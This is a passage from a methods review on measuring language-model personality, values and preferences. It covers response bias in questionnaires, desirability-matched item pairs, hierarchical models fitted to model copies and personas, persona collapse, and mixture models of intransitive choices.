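Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) built a test on the same principle in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already answered, covering openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-scored. For instance, agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less.

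With j again for the language model and i for the item, their measurement model is

x_ij = m + k_i(θ_j − m) + b_j + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ_j is the trait and b_j is the response bias. The sign k_i is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse one. Averaged over many items, a language model's forward answers come to θ + b and its reverse answers to 2m − θ + b. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Half the difference between the averages therefore gives the trait (measured from the midpoint), and half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias. The table applies this to three invented language models on a scale from 1 to 5.

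| Language model | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

B and C have the same trait level and differ only in how readily they agree, but a questionnaire with only forward items would make A and B look equally neurotic and C look much calmer.

The test for a whole panel is the correlation between forward and reverse averages across language models. If trait and bias are independent, with variances σ_θ² and σ_b², the covariance between the two averages is σ_b² − σ_θ². Each average has a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ², ignoring item noise. The correlation is therefore

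ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

and the share of between-subject variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. A panel that differs only in the trait has a correlation of −1, and a panel that differs only in bias has a correlation of +1.

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among language models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variance between people and 84% between language models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for language models. Without the five language models that gave the same number for every item, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74, so bias still accounts for more than three-quarters of the variance. Leaving out reverse items that contain a negation, which language models often misread, hardly changed the result.

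These percentages describe differences between language models, not the content of a typical answer. Bias dominates the differences, apparently both because it is large and because the language models hardly differ in the trait. Meyer and colleagues found that the language models scored near the midpoint of each trait but varied widely in bias. The ten proprietary language models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their bias was no larger than the median person's. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, though less strongly. Ten is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern from subjects with ordinary amounts of bias and very similar traits.

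A hierarchical model without a bias term, fitted only to forward items from such a panel, would estimate the variance between language models as σ_θ² + σ_b². If bias makes up 84% of that sum, the estimated standard deviation is 2.5 times the true one. Shrinkage does not correct this, because it removes noise and this bias is stable within a questionnaire. The panel average does not reveal the bias either, because some language models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing.

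The 16.9% idiosyncrasy in word ratings is consistent with this result. Kriegmair and Wulff measured idiosyncrasy as a share of the variance in single ratings. Meyer and colleagues split the variance in averages over dozens of items, where peculiar reactions to individual items mostly cancel. They also asked each item once at a temperature of zero, so their ε_ij includes what Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy. A language model can therefore react to many particular words in stable, peculiar ways and still have a trait score that is largely bias.

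### False reliability

Psychologists usually check a questionnaire by testing whether answers to its items agree with each other, after flipping the answers to reverse items. Language models can pass this check because of bias alone. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 personality and risk instruments, in which the share of reverse items ranged from none to half. Instruments with a larger share tended to have a lower average correlation between items, and this relationship was much stronger for language models (r = −0.95) than for people (r = −0.41). On instruments with few or no reverse items, language models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, which would normally count as good evidence of a coherent trait. On instruments where half the items were reversed, the average was about zero.

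This follows from the measurement model, in which two items worded in the same direction have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², while a forward item and a flipped reverse item have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². If bias makes up 84% of the between-model variance and same-direction items correlate at 0.61, forward and flipped reverse items will correlate at about −0.41. A long, balanced questionnaire has about equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so the average correlation is 0.10, which comes from the trait alone.

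A mixed logit also relies on high consistency across questions to detect lasting differences in taste. If the riskier option is always the second one, a lasting preference for second options produces exactly the same consistency as a lasting taste for risk. The risk instruments, which included choices between lotteries, showed more response bias (0.51 on Meyer and colleagues' index) than the personality questionnaire (0.30). In one of the lottery tasks, however, the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a language model that avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, as many people do, would appear to have a response bias.

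Balancing the order of the options keeps position bias from looking like a taste for risk, but the bias can still distort the estimates. Suppose a language model has a coefficient of 1 on safety and a pull of 2 towards whichever option comes first. It picks the safe option 95% of the time when that option is first and 27% of the time when it is second, or 61% overall. A logit with no position term would estimate the safety coefficient from that 61% as 0.45, less than half the true value. In a panel, language models with strong position bias would look as if they had weak preferences. A pooled choice model therefore needs both a balanced design and a separate position term for each language model, with its own variance across the panel.

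### One item-response model for nine language models

Some distortions depend on the content of an item, and reversing the wording does not reveal them. A language model that answers so as to appear calm will disagree that it worries and agree that it keeps its cool. Meyer and colleagues' test registers this as a real difference in neuroticism. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) studied such answers and tried to design a questionnaire to discourage them.

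Nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as the same 50 personas, each with known target levels of the five personality traits. Every model answered as each persona under two instructions, one to be honest and one to make a really good impression, and in two formats. In the first format, the model rated 60 statements for accuracy on a seven-point scale. In the second, it compared the same statements in 30 pairs, indicating which statement described it better and by how much, again on seven points.

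Okada and colleagues fitted one item-response model to each format. Item-response models, which testing organisations use to score exams, estimate the properties of the questions and of the respondents together. For a pair with statement L on the left and R on the right, the model computes

η = (a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L) / √2

where θ_R and θ_L are the respondent's levels of the traits that the two statements measure. The strength a is how closely a statement reflects its trait, and it is negative for reverse statements. Six thresholds per pair then turn η into probabilities for the seven answers through the logistic formula. With only two possible answers, this would be an ordinary logit. The respondent's traits take the place of coefficients and the strengths take the place of attributes, except that the strengths have to be estimated as well.

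Doubling every trait level and halving every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged, a problem that most choice models avoid. To fix the units, Okada and colleagues gave each trait a standard normal prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They treated the five traits as independent and gave the strengths and thresholds separate, broad priors. All the completed questionnaires in a format, up to 900 (nine language models × 50 personas × two instructions), shared the same strengths and thresholds. This puts every language model on one scale, so a trait level of 0.5 means the same for GPT-5 as for Claude Opus 4.5.

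However, this kind of pooling shares information about the statements, not about the language models. In the prior, two questionnaires from GPT-5 are as unrelated as one from GPT-5 and one from Claude. The statistical model therefore doesn't estimate an average for each language model or the spread between language models, as a mixed logit or a crossed model would. An analyst could add these by writing each trait level as a sum of terms for the language model, the persona, the instruction and their combinations, and fixing only the total variance. Okada and colleagues suggest a hierarchical version to account for the dependence within personas and the effects of the instructions.

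Meyer and colleagues' results make shared strengths and thresholds a strong assumption. If one language model tends to agree with everything, it needs different thresholds in the rating format. Common thresholds shift some of that agreement into the trait estimates, especially when the numbers of forward and reverse statements are unequal. The paired format avoids this problem because a language model cannot agree with both statements at once. A preference for the left or right side could still affect the answers, so Okada and colleagues randomised the sides.

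### Pairs matched for desirability

Pairing statements is of little use if one is obviously more flattering, so GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. Each model repeated the ratings to give 30 per statement. They also rated 100 adjectives this way, and their average ratings correlated at 0.95 with published human ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs, each with statements from two different traits. It first minimised the largest gap in desirability within any pair, then reduced the remaining gaps, while keeping the five traits equally represented. The largest gap in the final set was 0.18 points, and one pair, "Make friends easily" and "Get chores done right away", had no gap, with both statements scoring 8.07.

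With ordinary ratings, the instruction to make a good impression moved all nine language models in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. However, the traits estimated from the pairs followed the personas' targets less closely, with the correlation still at 0.5 or above for most language models.

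Okada and colleagues measured each shift as its average across the 50 personas divided by its standard deviation, so extra noise makes an effect look smaller. The paired format had half as many answers, which could have added noise. But even if that doubled the noise variance, the measure would fall by at most 29%, far too little to turn large effects into ones near zero. Most of the drop must therefore come from the matching or the need to compare. Without unmatched pairs, the experiment cannot separate the two.

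Matching pairs on desirability would also help in choice experiments, by keeping questions near the point of indifference, but it removes a difference that may be real. In this experiment, desirability was clearly a distortion, because the persona's target defined a correct answer. A language model answering for itself has no such target. If its training has made it choose whatever people approve of, that may be its strongest preference, and a questionnaire made up only of matched pairs could not detect it. To measure this preference, an experimenter should include some unmatched pairs and estimate a coefficient on desirability, which could vary across language models like any other coefficient.

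### Size, training and family as fixed effects

Another way to handle many language models is to explain their differences with known characteristics. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 language models. They converted the answers into scores on ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, tradition and benevolence. For each value they specify a regression of a language model's score under a neutral prompt:

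v = β₀ + β₁ log(size) + β₂ stage + β₃ family + ε

Size is the number of parameters, estimated for closed models. Stage is 0 for a base model, trained only to predict text, and 1 for a version trained further as an assistant. Family is the group a model belongs to, such as Llama, Qwen or GPT.

Here family is a fixed effect, so each family has its own constant and no distribution links the constants. Suppose that families differ with a standard deviation of 0.1 on some value, and that language models within a family also differ with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a family's only member scores 0.2 above average, the fixed-effects regression assigns the whole 0.2 to the family. A hierarchical model would assign 0.1 to the family and 0.1 to the individual language model, because the two standard deviations are equal. If the family had 20 members averaging 0.2 above the rest, the two methods would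 almost agree, with the regression assigning 0.20 to the family and the hierarchical model 0.19.

The fixed version is safer for estimating the effect of size because it compares large and small language models within the same family, so it doesn't matter if the developers of the largest models also use different training data. A hierarchical model assumes that family differences are unrelated to size, and its estimate can be wrong if they aren't. But the fixed version can't make a forecast for a family outside the data or estimate how much families vary in general.

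A more serious limitation is that the regression has one coefficient for training stage, as if assistant training moved every family in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues' map of value scores provides evidence against this: assistant training moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but moved early Llama models in a clearly different direction. The map compresses ten dimensions into two, which can distort directions. But if the effects do differ, a single coefficient averages them and may be near zero even when every family has changed. A hierarchical model would let the effect of training vary by family and estimate how much it varies, but it would need several families with both base and assistant versions.

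The regression also assumes that the value scores are accurate. Each survey question counts positively or negatively towards one or more values, so a general tendency to endorse items cancels out only for values whose positive and negative questions are balanced. Five language models assigned the questions to values by majority vote, which adds further uncertainty. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, but agreement among language models is weak evidence that the link is correct.

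Response bias could also produce some of the patterns that Zhang and colleagues attribute to values. They found that leading closed models had similar value profiles while smaller open ones were scattered, and concluded that smaller models had not yet formed a stable core of values. Meyer and colleagues found more response bias in open-weight models than in proprietary ones, in both directions, which would scatter their scores even if their values were identical. A partial check would be to subtract each language model's average across the ten values from each of its scores before fitting the regression. This removes any tendency to score high or low on everything. If the smaller models' scores then became more similar, bias would be the more likely explanation for that part of the scatter.

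## Hierarchical fits to copies and personas

A hierarchical model assumes that its units are draws from a population, which is plausible for different language models. But many studies build a panel from a single language model by running it dozens of times or giving it hundreds of personas. Copies with the same weights and prompt have the same coefficients, so the true spread between them should be zero. Personas differ, but only because the researcher wrote different prompts.

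### Copies that play alike

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) fitted hierarchical Bayesian models to people and to copies of language models playing the same game. Each subject plays an employee who decides 150 times whether to work or shirk, while a computer program plays an employer who decides whether to inspect. The subjects were 67 people and seven groups of 49 to 100 copies each. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 had two groups each, one of which had to predict the employer's move before choosing, and GPT-5 had one group.

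In the most elaborate of the fitted models, the player keeps an estimate q of the probability that the employer will not inspect, and updates it after each round:

q_new = q + η(a − q) + κ(c − ĉ)

Here a is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and c is 1 if the player worked and 0 if it shirked. The term ĉ is the player's estimate of the probability the employer gave to the player working. A player with κ = 0 tracks only the employer's past moves, while one with a positive κ also allows for the employer's reaction to the player's moves. The logistic formula, with a scale parameter, then turns q into a probability of working.

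Each subject has its own η, κ and scale, and the hierarchical model estimates the mean and spread of these parameters within each group. People differed, and those with a higher κ switched more often and earned more. In every group of copies, the estimated spread was close to zero.

Deterministic decoding doesn't fully explain why copies of the same model differed so little. Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 ran at a temperature of zero, but the employer's moves were partly random, so their copies responded to different histories. GPT-5 ran at a temperature of 1, and its copies hardly differed either.

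A second game, rock-paper-scissors, supports the same conclusion. Each person played against three opponents of increasing sophistication, but each copy played against only one. Sohail and colleagues therefore joined three copies into one artificial participant, and they found no significant effect on the parameter estimates in a permutation check. Joining three different people would blur any lasting differences between people, but the copies seem to have had no such differences. The estimated depth of strategic reasoning reached its maximum in 174 of the 188 artificial GPT-5 participants, compared with 80 of 184 people.

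A hundred copies of GPT-5 are therefore better understood as one subject with 15,000 choices. The difference in earnings between people and Gemini's copies has a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁴. More runs of Gemini could lower it further, but they would not increase the number of models in the panel.

### Why a vanishing variance destabilises the fit

Sohail and colleagues first used the same priors for the copies as for the people, and the group-level estimates were unstable. They consider the instability consistent with the similarity of the copies, but do not explain how one would lead to the other.

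Part of the explanation is that the data can't distinguish a small spread from an even smaller one. Suppose 50 copies each give an estimate with a standard error of 0.1. If the true standard deviation between copies, τ, is 0.01, the estimates will have a standard deviation of 0.1005, compared with 0.1000 if τ is 0.0001. Fifty copies are only enough to estimate the standard deviation of the estimates to within about 10%, so the two cases look the same. Yet the precision 1/τ², which many programs estimate instead of τ, is 10,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second. The sampler can move across this whole range without changing the fit, unless the prior prevents it.

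A small τ also slows the sampler. In each Gibbs cycle, the new group mean falls within about τ/√N of the average of the individual coefficients, and those coefficients have to stay within about τ of the group mean. With 50 copies and a τ of 0.01, the mean moves by about 0.0014 per round. If the uncertainty in the mean is 0.05, a random walk needs roughly 1,250 rounds to cover that range. With a τ of 0.3, it needs one or two. Several runs of a slow sampler can produce different estimates even when each appears to have converged.

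The group mean can remain uncertain even after thousands of choices if the copies hardly vary their play. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek's copies worked in 1.4% of rounds and changed their choice in 0.4%, whereas people worked in 34% and changed in 46%. A wide range of learning rates can produce a player that almost always shirks. The prior for people treated every group mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so it did not keep the estimate away from either end. For the copies, Sohail and colleagues replaced it with a prior whose density falls to zero at both ends, which probably explains why changing only the prior on the mean was enough to stabilise the fit.

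The prior on the spread stayed the same, and it limits how close to zero the estimated spread can get. In the hierarchical model, a coefficient with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(φ + 1), where the precision φ has an exponential prior with mean 10. Even if an analyst knew that all 50 copies had a coefficient of exactly 0.5, the most probable φ would be about 250, which implies a standard deviation of 0.03. A reported spread near zero therefore means the copies differ too little for the study to measure.

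A stable fit can also describe behaviour poorly. For DeepSeek with the plain prompt, the model that best predicted choices learns only from its own rewards. When Sohail and colleagues simulated play from this model, it worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for DeepSeek.

For copies given the same prompt, the simplest solution is to set τ to zero, which pools them completely. The analyst can still use the repeated runs to measure noise.

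### Differences between runs of a bandit task

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, estimated parameters for groups and for individual agents. They used bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options and has to learn their average rewards. In the simpler task, 45 people played 20 games, each with two options and ten rounds. In the harder one, 31 people chose among four options whose average rewards drift over 300 rounds. The language models came from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, with and without reasoning before each choice.

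The statistical models separate two kinds of exploration. Directed exploration means choosing an option because its reward is uncertain, and works like a positive coefficient on uncertainty. Random exploration means choosing less consistently, and works like a low scale. With reasoning, language models showed about as much of both kinds as people did on the simpler task, but their directed exploration remained less effective than people's on the harder one. Copies are enough for a group-level comparison like this if the conclusion covers only the language models and prompts studied.

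Among people, the spread between agents includes lasting differences in how they explore. Copies of one language model have no such differences, but early luck can still make them look different. Suppose two copies both choose at random in the first round and stay with that option if the reward is good. One might choose left ten times and the other right ten times. A statistical model with a constant taste for the left option would give them opposite coefficients. Including the reward history fixes this only if the assumed learning rule matches the one the copies follow. Otherwise, the mismatch can still appear as differences between agents.

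An analyst can test for lasting differences between agents by fitting each agent's odd-numbered and even-numbered games separately. If some agents consistently explore more than others, the two sets of estimates will correlate. For copies that keep no memory between games, the correlation should be near zero. In the harder task, every player faced one of three reward sequences fixed in advance, so comparing copies within a sequence removes differences due to the rewards on offer.

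### Personas made from survey respondents

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) uses 14,000 personas, each describing one real respondent to the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona lists 31 attributes: the respondent's country, nine facts about their circumstances, such as age and education, and 21 personal values, such as how much they care about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, and Suchecki and Florès compared the answers with those of the real respondents.

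The table shows variances averaged over the 15 questions, in units of the variance of people's answers to the same question.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by the 31 attributes | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

Real people with the same attributes often disagree, but a language model's answers depend mostly on the persona description. Sampling the model repeatedly does not reproduce that disagreement. When GPT-5-mini answered as 1,000 of the personas three times each, the intraclass correlation was 0.825, so most of the variance was between personas. The variance between runs was 0.098 in the table's units, about an eighth of the variance that the attributes leave unexplained in people.

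The number of effective dimensions measures how independently the 15 answers vary. Suchecki and Florès calculate it from the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, as (Σλ)²/Σλ². It is 15 when the answers are all unrelated and 1 when they all move together. Since Σλ² equals the sum of the squared correlations, the result also gives the typical size (root mean square) of a correlation between two questions, which is 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

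Noise in people's answers explains some of this gap, because it weakens correlations. If only 70% of the variance in each human answer is reliable, and we also correct for GPT-5-mini's variation between runs, the number of effective dimensions falls to about 7 for people and 4 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's answers would still be considerably more correlated with each other than people's are.

The language models also rely heavily on attributes whose wording resembles the question. When the question is about personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounts for 62% of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers. It accounts for 25% in people's answers, less than the country they live in does.

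The effect on the spread varies by question, so a researcher cannot correct it by multiplying the spread on every question by the same number. On whether children should learn obedience, the predictable variance alone in each language model's answers was about 1.2 times the total variance among people. On interest in politics, Gemini chose "quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of people, and their total variances were only 0.23 and 0.13 times the human variance, respectively.

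### Persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use the term "persona collapse" for a population of personas that varies less than it should given their descriptions. They gave 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes, to eight language models, most of them open-weight. The tasks were a 44-item personality questionnaire, 131 moral scenarios and a self-introduction that each persona wrote three times.

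The intraclass correlation, averaged over seven linguistic features of the self-introductions, ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. Most of MiniMax's variation is therefore between texts written by the same persona. Averaging three texts per persona would give shrinkage weights of about 0.38 for MiniMax and 0.76 for Qwen, so a hierarchical model would pull MiniMax's persona averages more than halfway to the group mean. Qwen's correlation is higher partly because its introductions follow rigid templates.

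Xiao and colleagues compared the personas' questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. They measured coverage, the share of these people who had at least one persona about as close to them as their nearest human neighbours, and found that it ranged from 6% to 80%. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage only slowly. As with copies, running the same language model more times doesn't supply the missing variation.

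Differences between personas can also be too large. Each persona description assigned a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. Every language model that followed these levels closely (a rank correlation above 0.9) separated the high and low personas by more than six within-group standard deviations on average. The largest gap was 13.7. Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with typical group differences of 0.1 to 0.5 in human research, which is unfair because the prompts assign the trait directly. A fairer benchmark is the gap between the top and bottom thirds of people on a normally distributed trait, which is about four within-group standard deviations and still smaller than these models' average gaps.

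A language model's answers can collapse to a narrow range on one task but not on another. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality items, but on the moral scenarios it used the widest range of answers among the eight models. A spread estimated on one kind of question may therefore not predict the spread on another well.

### What a mixed logit over personas estimates

When the subjects are personas in one language model, we can write the coefficients of persona i as

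β_i = b + Γz_i + r_i

where z_i lists the persona's attributes and Γ describes how strongly the language model reacts to them. The term r_i is a stable remainder that the attributes do not predict linearly. If r_i is unrelated to the attributes, the covariance matrix that a mixed logit estimates is

Ω = Γ Var(z) Γᵀ + Var(r)

The researcher sets Var(z) by choosing the personas, and Γ comes from the language model. Even if the personas match a real population perfectly, Ω describes that population's preferences only if people's preferences depend on the attributes in the same way as the model's and have equally large remainders.

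In the survey data, neither condition holds. After subtracting the variation between runs, about 0.52 of GPT-5-mini's variance lies between personas. The attributes predict 0.47, leaving about 0.05. For people, the attributes predict 0.19, and if 70% of the variance in their answers is reliable, the stable remainder is about 0.51. The personas' total spread is therefore too narrow (0.52 against 0.70), while the part the attributes predict is about 2.4 times too wide. These figures come from ratings, so they show the likely direction of the error in a choice model but not its size.

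Analysts often use respondents' characteristics to predict their coefficients, so the mixing distribution describes only the remaining variance, Var(r). With personas this variance is likely to be small, which can make the fit unstable in the same way as a fit to copies. The analyst could drop the random term and directly estimate Γ, the effects of the characteristics on the coefficients.

The estimates can still help predict how the same language model will act for a new user whose description it receives, but they are much less useful for predicting people. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the matched respondents and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26, while a regression on the same attributes, trained on human answers, reached 0.44.

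### Crossing personas with language models

With only one language model, a researcher can't tell which shifts come from the personas and which from the model. Suchecki and Florès gave the same personas to Gemini and GPT-5-mini and asked whether most people can be trusted. Gemini's personas averaged 0.56 human standard deviations below the real respondents and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.49 above them, so either model alone would have given a misleading picture of how trusting the population is.

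In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design, giving each of seven language models the same three personas, with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. They wrote each persona in three prompt formats and ran each combination of model, persona and format 50 times, plus 50 runs per model without a persona. After each run, the model completed a self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, language model for 0.3%, prompt format for 0.5% and the residual for 6.8%.

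Persona accounts for a large share of the variance partly because the study included extreme personas. The average scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 for the low, moderate and high personas. If the study had included only the moderate and high personas, persona would have accounted for about 71% of the variance.

The small shares for language model and prompt are also misleading, because the fitted equation has no terms for combinations of factors. With the moderate persona, the average score ranged from 15.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22.1 for GPT OSS. Describing the persona with numerical ratings instead of text lowered the moderate score from 21.1 to 15.1 but raised the high score from 28.2 to 30.1. These opposite shifts partly cancel when the equation estimates one effect per prompt format. Within the moderate persona, format accounts for about 40% of the variance. The residual also includes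 the effects of these combinations, although Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret it as fluctuation between runs.

The table shows why the combinations matter for preferences, using invented price sensitivities for three language models acting for three personas.

| Persona | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Parent | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
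| Executive | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If a researcher runs the student persona only on model C and the executive persona only on model A, the gap between them is 0.3, although their average gap within a language model is 1.0. With all nine combinations of persona and language model, the researcher can separate the effects. Persona accounts for 58% of the variance, language model for 9% and their interaction for 33%. The standard deviation across personas is 0.82 in model B and 0.08 in model C, so a mixed logit over personas would give about ten times as much spread in model B as in model C.

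In this example, the language models differ mainly in how strongly they react to a description. A simpler equation can capture that:

β_ij = b + m_j + a_j p_i

Here p_i is the average effect of persona i, m_j is language model j's own shift, and a_j is its responsiveness. If p is 0.5 for the student, 0 for the parent and −0.5 for the executive, responsiveness values of 0.8, 2.0 and 0.2 reproduce the table exactly. Real language models may respond strongly to one attribute and weakly to another. That would require a separate effect for each combination, with partial pooling where cells have few choices.

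The design should also include a condition with no persona, because m_j otherwise depends on which personas the researcher chose. It needs at least two wordings, because in the ADHD experiment a single format would have shifted the moderate persona's score by several points and the data would not have revealed the shift.

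## Mixture models of preference within and between language models

A persona changes a language model's choices through the prompt, but choices can also conflict when the prompt stays the same. Over many repetitions, a language model may usually pick A over B and B over C, yet C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that such a language model switches between several internally consistent orderings. They mean this as a description of behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism. If they are right, each language model needs more than one set of coefficients, and in a pooled model, switching within language models can look like differences between them.

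### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model is a logit model of pairwise choices in which each item has a single score θ instead of attributes. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models has several sets of scores. For each comparison, the language model draws ordering k with probability π_k and then chooses by that ordering's scores:

P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk))) ]

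Here α_k is the probability that a choice is a coin toss. Chawla and colleagues added it because language models often decline difficult choices or say they are picking at random.

In this invented example, a language model makes each comparison using one of two orderings, never a coin toss. For 40% of comparisons, it ranks A above B above C, with gaps of 4 between neighbouring scores. For the other 60%, it uses the reverse ranking, with gaps of 1.

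| Comparison | First ordering | Second ordering | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 98% | 27% | 55% |
| B beats C | 98% | 27% | 55% |
| A beats C | over 99% | 12% | 47% |

The language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although neither of the two orderings in the mixture contains a cycle. The first ordering already picks A over B almost every time, so doubling the gap between A and B can hardly raise that rate. The second ordering mildly favors B over A, and doubling the gap there cuts the rate at which it picks A from 27% to 12%.

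A single ordering can't produce these rates. If each item has one score and the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every item, preferences must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, A should beat C at least 55% of the time, but it does so only 47% of the time.

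### Tests on seven language models

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight language models four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine experiment, a large online study of moral dilemmas. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and under four prompt wordings, with random letters labelling the options.

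To check whether chance could explain the violations, they fitted a curve in which an item's probability of winning rises with its lead in average win rate, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. In nearly every case, the observed choices were less transitive than the simulated ones. The curve only approximates a single ordering, and works best when the items' scores are close together. The excess violations remained when they repeated the test within each combination of wording and option order.

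They then fitted the mixture with up to five orderings, and measured the effective number as

k_eff = exp(−Σ_k π_k log π_k)

This is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. An asterisk marks fits whose sampler converged poorly.

| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
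| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The number exceeds 1.5 in 19 of the 28 combinations. The two values of 4.9 are close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method recovered mixtures of five orderings less accurately than mixtures of fewer orderings.

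A language model can have several orderings without having several systems of values, because multiple orderings also appear on questions with a correct answer. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek's orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third among the 50 cities, and the ordering with the most weight ranks it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They interpret multiple orderings on the moral task as plural values, but confusion could produce the same statistical pattern there.

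### Predicting held-out pairs

Extra orderings can improve the fit to the estimation data just by fitting noise, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted all comparisons of the pairs in each group from a fit to the other four. They compared the mixture with a single Bradley–Terry ordering, both with and without coin tosses. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture's squared error was no higher than that of either alternative. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and populations.

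Chawla and colleagues attribute the weak results to the fits for jokes and populations being close to a single ordering. Their estimates contradict this, since five language models clearly had more than one ordering for jokes and four did for populations. Some of the extra orderings may reflect sampling noise, or they may affect too few pairs to change the average error.

The opposite mismatch occurs on the moral dilemmas. One ordering best describes Gemma 4's choices, yet they violate transitivity more than those of GPT-OSS, which has almost four orderings. The median excess over the simulated shortfall is 3.3 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A single ordering can't produce such violations, so switching between orderings does not explain all of them.

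### Moral orderings in people and in two Gemma models

Human answers to the moral dilemmas also split into several orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, tends to protect children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Another, with a weight of 26%, protects law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives. These weights are shares of comparisons, not of people. Because the statistical model draws an ordering separately for each answer, it can't distinguish a population in which 26% of people always follow the second ordering from one in which everyone follows it 26% of the time.

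Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B has two orderings, neither of which matches either of the main human ones. The two models' overall rankings correlate at only 0.06. Chawla and colleagues interpret the difference as the larger, newer model succeeding at alignment where the earlier one did not, but a comparison of two models can't separate the effects of size, generation and training. In a hierarchical model with a developer level, a tight prior on the differences within a developer would pull the estimates for both Gemma models towards an average that describes neither.

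Comparing orderings instead of averages can change which language models look alike. Some of DeepSeek's orderings agree with some of GPT-OSS's, although the two models' overall moral rankings are dissimilar. Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS have similar overall rankings, but some of their orderings conflict. With up to 25 pairs of orderings to compare, some agreement will arise by chance. For unrelated rankings of 50 items, the highest of 25 correlations would typically be about 0.28.

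### Other explanations for the same choices

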